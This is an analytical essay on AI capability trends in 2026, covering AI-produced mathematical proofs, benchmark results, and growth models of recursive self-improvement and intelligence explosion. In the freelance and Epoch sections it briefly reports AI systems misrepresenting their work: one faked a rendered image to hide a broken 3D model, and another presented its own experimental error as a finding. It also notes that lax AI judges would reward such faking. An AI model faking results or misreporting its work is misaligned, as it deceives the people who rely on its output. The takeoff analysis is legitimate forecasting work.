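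The success rate is a lower bound on what the model could have done, because OpenAI mostly gave it a single prompt for each problem, as Mowshowitz reported that October. A second attempt might have taken a different approach and worked. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 9.3 per cent chance of producing a result, ten attempts at each problem would have produced results on about 62 per cent of them. But if 372 problems were easy for the model and the rest were out of its reach, ten attempts would have produced no additional results. Rerunning a sample of the failures would show which case is closer to the truth. This would be fairly cheap, since Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

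More effort seems to have helped at least once. OpenAI says that one of the strongest results, on the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that the result took far more than three hours.

Another result concerns a limit on computation. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model proved that no program can do this for solutions in fractions either. The proof relies on two other new results from the release. Like Turing's theorem, this limit applies to every AI.

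Success rates from other collections are hard to compare with this one because they depend on who chose the problems. By May 2025 mathematicians had tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In February 2026 an OpenAI model attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. It probably solved at least five, one fewer than the company first thought, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

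Some announcements do not say how many problems the AI attempted. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten important results in August 2026 that had needed only about $2,000 worth of computing, but did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed a success rate of at most 1 to 5 per cent, and pointed instead to a set of 50 open problems that Epoch AI maintains, of which AI had then solved three. Each problem comes with a program that can check proposed solutions. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page stopped displaying failed AI attempts in June.

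### From a failed attempt to a proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The function encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) reports that a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent.

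OpenAI's October result ruled out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they could lie. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving something so strong without proving the hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Alpöge released only this code and a four-page note, with no paper explaining the argument. Two Lean organisations endorsed the proof the next day, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement of "full confidence" in it.

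So Claude's failure in August was at the edge of its ability, far from any ceiling. But better AI may not be the only reason for the later success. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It is not known whether either could have found the proof alone. In September, Epoch AI had introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases, after people directing an AI solved several problems that they probably could not have solved without it.

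*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. Only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which it might find by trying enough cases. Counterexamples made up a quarter of people's results in the previous decade. AI's success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many times it tried and failed to solve the remaining problems.

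The mathematician Tao (2026) worries that good open problems are becoming scarce. Anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most such problems are too easy or too hard to teach anybody anything. So juggins's claim that there is always a harder problem may hold for mathematics even if people run out of harder ones they want solved.

### Two tests that fell within months

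The successors to the first ARC-AGI test were difficult for AI only briefly. On ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same kind, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025. By November 2026, the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, verified the result.

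That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The set-up is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much it remembers. With the standard set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, a result that Mowshowitz (2026) includes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI had already found that two settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. One let it keep its reasoning from previous moves, and the other condensed a long history so that the model could continue.

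GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points higher with the adapted set-up than with the standard one. The adapted score is better evidence about a ceiling, since it shows what at least one AI system can do. The standard score may be a better guide for a company that plans to give a model an unfamiliar job without first building special software.

### Work that AI still fails at

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good. When the test came out in October 2025, the best AI succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing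 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A single score leaves out the details of the July failures. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room.

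AI success rates on freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed, so the half-life that fits software tasks does not describe freelance work in general. AI still could not do some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music, but it could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Part of the rise by July came from better ways of running the models. The Center for AI Safety added a second AI that criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision.

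FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in late October, tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a change written by an AI. A maintainer can reject a change that works, for instance because it makes the program much harder to maintain. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements for an employee's work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the tested models too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much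 information that the graphic was hard to read. The models did better at coding and data analysis.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including two new ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI ability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

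Errors add up across requirements as they do across steps, so a model can meet most of the requirements and still fail every task. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each independently 82 per cent of the time, it will meet all 20 only about 2 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per requirement, it would complete the task 54 per cent of the time. A seemingly modest improvement could therefore take AI from passing almost none of these tasks to passing many. But the requirements are probably not equally difficult. Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easier ones first, in which case the last few could take much longer.

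### Moving outward, or collecting in one place

One interpretation of these results is that the problems AI fails at are getting harder at a steady pace. AI used to fail at olympiad problems and later at research problems, and on this view it will soon fail mainly at even harder ones. Its progress on bathroom designs and research plans would then be at an earlier point on the same curve.

The other reading is that failures are becoming concentrated in open-ended tasks, where it is hard to tell whether the result is good. A computer can check whether a proof in Lean is correct or a player has won a game, so developers can train models on both by reinforcement learning. No such check exists for whether a graphic makes a finding clear, and AI judges do not yet solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall result matched human evaluations of earlier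 models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's freelance work, whereas people had passed 6.25 per cent. A judge that never opens the 3D file will accept the faked bathroom, so training a model on that judge's verdicts would reward faking.

Still, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it might give developers some useful guidance. AI has also improved quickly at freelance work, however hard that work is to check. We can compare this improvement with progress on the ARC tests by using the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. In the S-shaped curve described earlier, the odds grow by the same factor in each period if progress is steady.

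| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 per cent, May 2025 | 95.8 per cent | About 2 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1 per cent, March 2026 | 79 per cent | Under 1 month |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5 per cent, October 2025 | 41.3 per cent | Just under 3 months |

Progress was slowest on the open-ended test, as the second reading predicts, but only slightly slower than on ARC-AGI-2. Some of the difference may come from how the tests are built. If a test's tasks are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability can let a model solve most of them at once. The freelance projects in the open-ended test vary more in difficulty, so scores on them would rise more slowly even if a computer could check every result. All three tests also started with tasks that AI could hardly do, but choosing tasks this way cannot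 explain why scores on those same tasks later rose.

AI seems to lag on open-ended work rather than stay stuck on it, so a weaker version of the second reading fits the evidence better than the strong version, which already looks wrong. Ease of checking also doesn't fully explain AI's uneven results. On Epoch's indices, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Computers can check much of the work in both fields, so the gap probably has more to do with how each company trained its model.

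### What the next year could settle

If the tasks that AI fails at are getting steadily harder, scores on the Remote Labor Index should rise quickly. AI's odds of success on it grew about 27-fold in the index's first year or so. Another 27-fold increase at the same pace would take the score to about 95 per cent around the end of 2027. AI should also start to meet Epoch's standard on whole tasks, including planning research, and its remaining failures should mostly be on new tests.

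If failures are increasingly concentrated in open-ended work, the score should rise more slowly and unevenly. AI might complete nearly all the projects whose briefs specify exactly what the client wants, such as a data analysis with a known answer, but still fail at many that require taste. On Epoch's tasks, models would meet nearly every factual and technical requirement but miss the important finding.

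Both readings predict more proofs, so more proofs would not help to decide between them. If 68 of djbinder's 100 problems are still open and AI resolves 32 per cent of the remainder every six months, about 31 will be left in December 2027, which would be unsurprising under either reading. Mathematics could still provide evidence if researchers measured how well AI does the open-ended parts, such as choosing a fruitful question or explaining the Riemann proof so that other mathematicians can learn from it.

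Breaking down the Remote Labor Index by type of project would help, but it has only 240 projects. If they were split into two groups of 120, with success rates near 40 per cent, chance alone could produce a gap of 12 points. The index covers 23 kinds of work, with about ten projects each, which is too few to show where AI is lagging.

A clearer test would use pairs of tasks that take professionals about the same time. For example, one task could be to reproduce a given chart from its data, which a computer could check. The other could be to design a chart that makes the data's main finding clear, judged by people who do not know who made it. If successive models improved equally fast on both kinds of task, the difficulty of checking the work would not be what holds AI back on the second kind.

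The tasks would also have to stay the same from year to year, because dropping the ones AI has mastered would hide its progress. Before its October results, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. Epoch has also handed part of that work over to AI.

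## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better

Improving AI is the task that matters most to a fast takeoff. An AI that was very bad at bathroom design could still start a fast takeoff if it was good enough at AI research. But AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of one-time gains: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

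AI can help improve AI without causing a takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that most technologies arguably feed back into their own development, as when engineers use computers to design better chips. The paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the rarer case in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without extra people or computing power.

### Faster researchers and harder problems

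Suppose an AI takes 12 months to build a successor that does research twice as fast. The successor then builds one twice as fast as itself, and so on. If every doubling took the same amount of work, the second would take six months and the third three. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes 1.5 or 2.5 times as much work as the one before.

| Doubling | Time at 1.5 times the work | Time at 2.5 times the work |
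|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9 months | 15 months |
| 3rd | 6.8 months | 18.8 months |
| 5th | 3.8 months | 29.3 months |
| 10th | 0.9 months | 89.4 months |
| All ten together | 3.8 years | 33 years |

Suppose the first doubling of the AI's research speed takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months. Progress speeds up even though the research keeps getting harder, because the AI's speed grows by more than the work does. If the work exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes 12 months. If it grows 2.5 times, each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last.

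Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore not enough to rule out a takeoff. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026) summarises an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. But the work per doubling rises in both columns of the table, and progress slows in only one.

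Economists describe the same race with an equation. Let *A* be the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed stock of computers. In a model from 1995 by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord adapts, *A* grows at the speed

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

*L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is how productive each researcher is. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. If *λ* is 1, twice the labour produces twice the output, and if it is 0.5, twice the labour produces only 1.4 times the output. The exponent *β* reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *L* is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

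d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

If *r* is 1, *A* grows exponentially, and if *r* is below 1, it grows more slowly. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. With no duplicated work, *r* is about 1.4 when each doubling takes 1.5 times the work, and about 0.7 when it takes 2.5 times.

Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of research labour, not of intelligence, because *A* measures efficiency. Taken literally, the model could end with a billion tireless researchers no cleverer than today's AI. Ord treats this as something like a lower bound on what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

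### Gains that keep shrinking

An older form of the sceptical argument concerned how far AI would improve more than how fast. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that AI systems usually improve quickly at first and then run into diminishing returns. A system could keep improving itself forever and still stay below a fixed limit. If it started at 100 and gained 50, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, it would never exceed 200.

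Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, answered Walsh's arguments one by one in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He reached similar conclusions but thought a singularity more likely, and argued that a limit on intelligence could still be far above the human level. In Walsh's own example, the height of the ceiling depends on how steeply returns diminish. If each gain were 90 per cent of the one before instead of half, the system would approach 600, and at 99 per cent it would approach 5,100.

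Walsh's series also doesn't specify how long each gain takes. The system would reach its limit on a definite date if each gain took half as long as the one before, but would approach it ever more slowly if each took twice as long.

### How long each round takes

Ord's main result concerns the generation time, which is how long one round of self-improvement takes, from one AI to the better one it helps build. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in steps, because a new model can't help with research until its training is finished.

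For *A* to reach infinity by a certain date, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation times would have to add up to a finite total. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which they do. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months and so on, the doublings take four years in total. But if the generation times are one year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit even though the times approach zero.

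Ord proves that *A* grows towards a vertical asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in *A* add up to an infinite one. Gains of the same size each generation are enough to meet the second condition. If the generation times shrink too slowly to have a finite total, there is no asymptote, however large the gains are.

A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite growth by any date, but still allows very fast growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can now take three months or more. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times the work of the last, as before, but always takes at least three months. The sixth doubling is the first to reach this minimum. By month 48, when the AI would otherwise have become infinitely fast, it has completed eight doublings and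 is 256 times as fast as at the start. It then keeps doubling four times a year, a 16-fold annual improvement. Growth could be faster still if the AI used its extra speed to make a larger improvement in each three-month round, but it would remain finite.

Companies can shorten some rounds by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training or by making training more efficient, according to Chan and colleagues, though nobody knows how far either could go. Ord says that each pass through a possible feedback loop could take anywhere from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

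Ord thinks a floor on generation time is likely and describes four phases that might result. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of their work, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its floor, AI improves at a fast but constant exponential rate. Finally, progress levels off at one of the ceilings Ord lists.

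Someone living through this might find it hard to tell which phase they were in. If *A* grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would be growing faster than any exponential, but if that pattern continued it would not become infinite in a finite time. Ord also warns that a takeoff could be dangerous even without an unusual growth curve. If AI only made research ten times as fast, people would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

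### Estimates of the returns

To find out whether AI research is past the break-even point, researchers usually estimate the ratio *λ* / *β*. They often call it *r* too, although Ord's *r* is a sum. Both equal 1 at break-even. The ratio measures returns to research, and shows how many times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives a common way to estimate it. As Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains,

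returns = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when an AI reaches the same performance with less computing power. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) measured inputs by the number of researchers in the field. They found that software was probably improving faster than that number was growing, which would put returns above 1.

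Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cite a more recent study by Ho and Whitfill. Its central estimates of returns in three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research, returns stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as an input. Suppose efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles. Returns are ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. But some of the improvement may have come from more computers for experiments. If inputs grow fourfold when computers are counted too, returns are only ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.8. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates would require companies to reveal how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do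 research.

Tadepalli objects that these models let large numbers of weak researchers replace a few brilliant ones. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research a computer can do on tasks AI already handles) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all).

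AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that only people can do limit research progress. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90 per cent of them, the maximum is about 370-fold. If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the same computers have to spread their work over more tasks.

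Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. The table converts estimates of efficiency returns into the terms of the earlier example.

| Estimate | Returns to research | Work for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, highest of three subfields | 1.9 | 1.4 times |
| Ho and Whitfill, lowest of three subfields | 1.2 | 1.8 times |
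| Tadepalli, upper end of range | 2.52 | 1.3 times |
| Tadepalli, central estimate | 1.07 | 1.9 times |
| Tadepalli, lower end of range | 0.45 | 4.7 times |

The central estimates are all above break-even, but Tadepalli's is only just above it, and its uncertainty range includes both a rapid acceleration and a marked slowdown. An explosion driven by software alone occurred in 49 per cent of simulations that allowed for these uncertainties. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, so 49 per cent may be too high.

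Davidson accepts that the usual method overstates returns. Some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Companies have kept making their training runs larger, so part of the measured gain came from extra computing power, which would hardly grow during a software explosion. Davidson expects the overstatement to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

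But even a small correction could matter near break-even. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a gain of about 3.3 times, measured the usual way, is only 2.5 times when computing power stays the same. Returns depend on the logarithms of these figures, so they would fall by about a quarter, and an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the real correction is.

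Experiments could be a much bigger obstacle. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. In the baseline model, extra labour makes up for the shortage easily. In another model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, it hardly helps. The same data are therefore consistent with either a takeoff or none, depending on whether researchers can learn what works in a huge AI system by testing small ones.

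### Naam's weaker loop

Ramez Naam, who argued that hard problems would hold AI back, has also made the most detailed case that the feedback loop of AI improving AI is too weak to sustain itself. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) estimates that the loop has roughly a tenth to a fifth of the strength it would need, even if AI did all the research. Naam says the estimate could be wrong, and still expects AI to keep improving far faster than nearly any other technology.

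Naam sees diminishing returns at every step of the loop. Suppose better AI leads to more research activity, the activity leads to more useful results, and the results lead to better AI. If each step passes on only half of a small percentage increase, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, so a 10 per cent improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of 1.25 per cent.

Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI, where the use of AI per researcher, measured in tokens, rose 124-fold but the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. On average, each doubling in tokens went with about 7 per cent more experiments. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested. Anthropic has reported that better AI was key to maintaining its pace of progress, from which Naam infers that AI may have to keep improving just to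 prevent a slowdown.

The comparison of tokens and experiments may reflect the company's circumstances more than the returns to research. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments, however many ideas its agents produce. The agents might also choose better experiments, which a simple count would not measure. People still had to read the results and decide what to do next, and this could limit the agents less if AI took over the whole process. Naam replies that full automation would not remove the diminishing returns. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that returns would diminish as steeply as they do now.

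The much higher estimates of returns have the opposite weakness, because they rest on the assumption that once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency is as good as doubling the research workforce. If duplicated work and shortages of computing power reduce the gains, the true figure could be well below 1 but still above Naam's.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up AI progress. In the growth model, if computing power keeps growing steadily, a loop of strength *g* below 1 multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1 / (1 − *g*). With Naam's values of 0.1 to 0.2, AI would improve 11 to 25 per cent faster than without the feedback.

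### A million agents

Naam (2026) followed up in October with an argument about swarms, or large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* finds that more agents mainly add speed. A larger swarm can solve many problems sooner, but its ability to solve harder problems rises very little with its size and may stop rising altogether.

This would matter a great deal, because models of an intelligence explosion usually have research output rising as some power of the number of researchers. If output rises with the square root, going from one agent to a billion brings nearly 15,000 times the gain of going from one to ten. If each tenfold increase instead brings the same gain, going from one to a billion brings only nine times the gain of going from one to ten. Naam's charts show a similar gap between the models' assumptions and the experimental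 results so far, although the data cover far fewer than a billion agents.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that adding agents and computing power will bring more and more repetition and loss, so that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

But much AI research consists of separate, moderately hard problems, such as finding a faster way to run one part of a program. A swarm that solved thousands of these at once could improve AI considerably, even if none of the solutions were brilliant. Swarms may also do better on hard problems than Naam's data suggest. In an introduction to Naam's October essay, Smith notes that many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That success does not show how much a smaller group of agents would have achieved.

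### Can AI practise AI research?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research will soon progress as suddenly as mathematics has. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that AI learns fastest where it can check its results, and that AI research offers many checks, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

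Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel answers, thinks this skips the hard part, which is defining a measure that an AI can't game and finding data from which the AI can learn what the measure is meant to capture. Both have to happen before the AI can improve its score. Patel replies that researchers have mostly improved training data by filtering it better and generating more of it, which takes skill in AI research but no expertise in other fields. He bases this on a study that compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than model designs did.

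If Patel is right, AI may soon be able to do nearly all of AI research. Even then, the research could yield less over time, because a perfect AI researcher would still have fewer and fewer good ideas left to find. Patel says that AI has advanced in mathematics partly by solving the easier problems, and AI research could run out of easy problems.

### What the companies have measured

Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, with only high-level supervision by people. Chan and colleagues put the March figure at 1 per cent. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs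 and 25 per cent at writing code that serves models to users.

These figures show that AI is taking over research work quickly, but neither measures returns to research. Suppose AI leads 26 per cent of the research at each of two companies, and each company doubles its total research effort so far. If the first company doubles its AI's efficiency while the second improves it by 40 per cent, returns are 1 at the first and about 0.5 at the second, even though both would report the same 26 per cent.

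OpenAI's success rate is closer to what Tadepalli calls capability, the share of tasks that AI can do. But the rate covers only the tasks that staff chose to give the agents. If staff gave them harder tasks, the rate could fall even as the agents improved.

Counts of code have a similar problem. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued that a company can write much more code without doing proportionally more research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher can do at most twice as much research, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. The researcher might still write ten times as much code, for instance to test ideas that weren't worth testing when code took longer to write.

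*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation of AI's effect on progress at Anthropic, which drew on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The overall figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

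This weakens one part of Naam's case, which, in Smith's summary, includes the claim that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR found such a sign about six weeks after Naam published his case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's report as finding no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

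Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because the first few months could look identical whether or not it can. If AI gives a company twice as much research labour, progress speeds up at once, whatever the returns. It would then keep accelerating if returns were above 1, but would slow again as ideas got harder to find if returns were below 1 and computing power stopped increasing.

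Companies could distinguish them with data they probably already have or could collect. Davidson suggests that a company train a model with its newest algorithms and the same amount of computing power it used a year earlier, then calculate how much its old algorithms would have needed for the same result. The returns would be the year's growth in efficiency divided by its growth in research inputs. Ord also wants companies to report their generation times, because returns above 1 would lead to a much slower takeoff if each new model still took three months to train.

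## Whether superhuman AI must learn by failing in the real world

An AI doing AI research can test most of its ideas inside a data centre, but it can't test there whether a drug works or a company will survive. If a superhuman AI could replace most real-world trials with thought and simulation, it might become very good at such tasks before anyone outside saw it fail. If it had to learn by trying, as juggins believes, people would see many of its failures and might have time to respond.

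### What physicists could not have worked out by thinking

In 1896 the physicist Wilhelm Wien published a formula for how much light of each wavelength a hot object gives off. Max Planck replaced it in October 1900 with another, which became the starting point of quantum mechanics. Planck's prediction divided by Wien's is

1 / (1 − e^(−*x*)),

where *x* is roughly 14,400 divided by the wavelength in micrometres and the temperature in kelvins. For green light from a furnace at 1,500 kelvin, the two predictions differ by about three parts in 100 million. For infrared light with a wavelength of 51 micrometres, Planck's is nearly six times as large. Planck found his formula only after colleagues in Berlin had measured light at such long wavelengths and found more of it than Wien's law allowed.

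A much better mind might have suspected earlier that something was wrong. Physicists already knew that hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, and their theories could not explain why. But there were many conceivable replacements for those theories, and measurements of visible light could not have shown that Planck's formula was better than Wien's. The rule for updating on evidence makes this exact:

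odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence under theory A / chance of the evidence under theory B).

When both theories predict the same readings, the fraction is 1 and the evidence leaves the odds unchanged, however long anyone thinks about it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay on LessWrong, argues more generally that any set of data supports only a limited amount of inference. Thinking can still show that one theory is simpler than another, or that a theory has a consequence nobody had noticed.

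### The falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks people are nowhere near this limit. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and over seven weeks they spell out about 4.2 million binary digits. The digits encode a picture of a universe with different physics. Another picture arrives every ten years, and by the fifth, scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see. The aliens sending the pictures think so slowly that people have half a billion years to plan while three days pass for the aliens, who never suspect that anyone is outwitting them.

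Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that there is a limit to what evidence can show, because each binary digit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But 4.2 million digits could in principle pick out one of 2 to the power of 4.2 million possibilities.

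The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in 2023 that most of the digits in a video are irrelevant to the question. In Newton's theory, two apples attract each other, but if they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, gravity moves each only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. The webcam shows only that things accelerate downwards, which would also happen if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. Once a few frames have established this, thousands more add almost nothing. To measure the attraction between ordinary objects, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with heavy lead balls and shield it from draughts.

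titotal illustrated the reply with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated. The software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have discovered either theory from the pictures.

The two writers are partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky says that the AI would have thought of general relativity, which is possible, since Riemann invented the geometry the theory uses before physicists needed it. titotal argues that the AI would not have good reason to believe the theory, and this is right. The heroes of Yudkowsky's story also have more than pictures to work with, because they read the aliens' physics papers and trick someone in the aliens' world into mixing chemicals for them before they build anything there.

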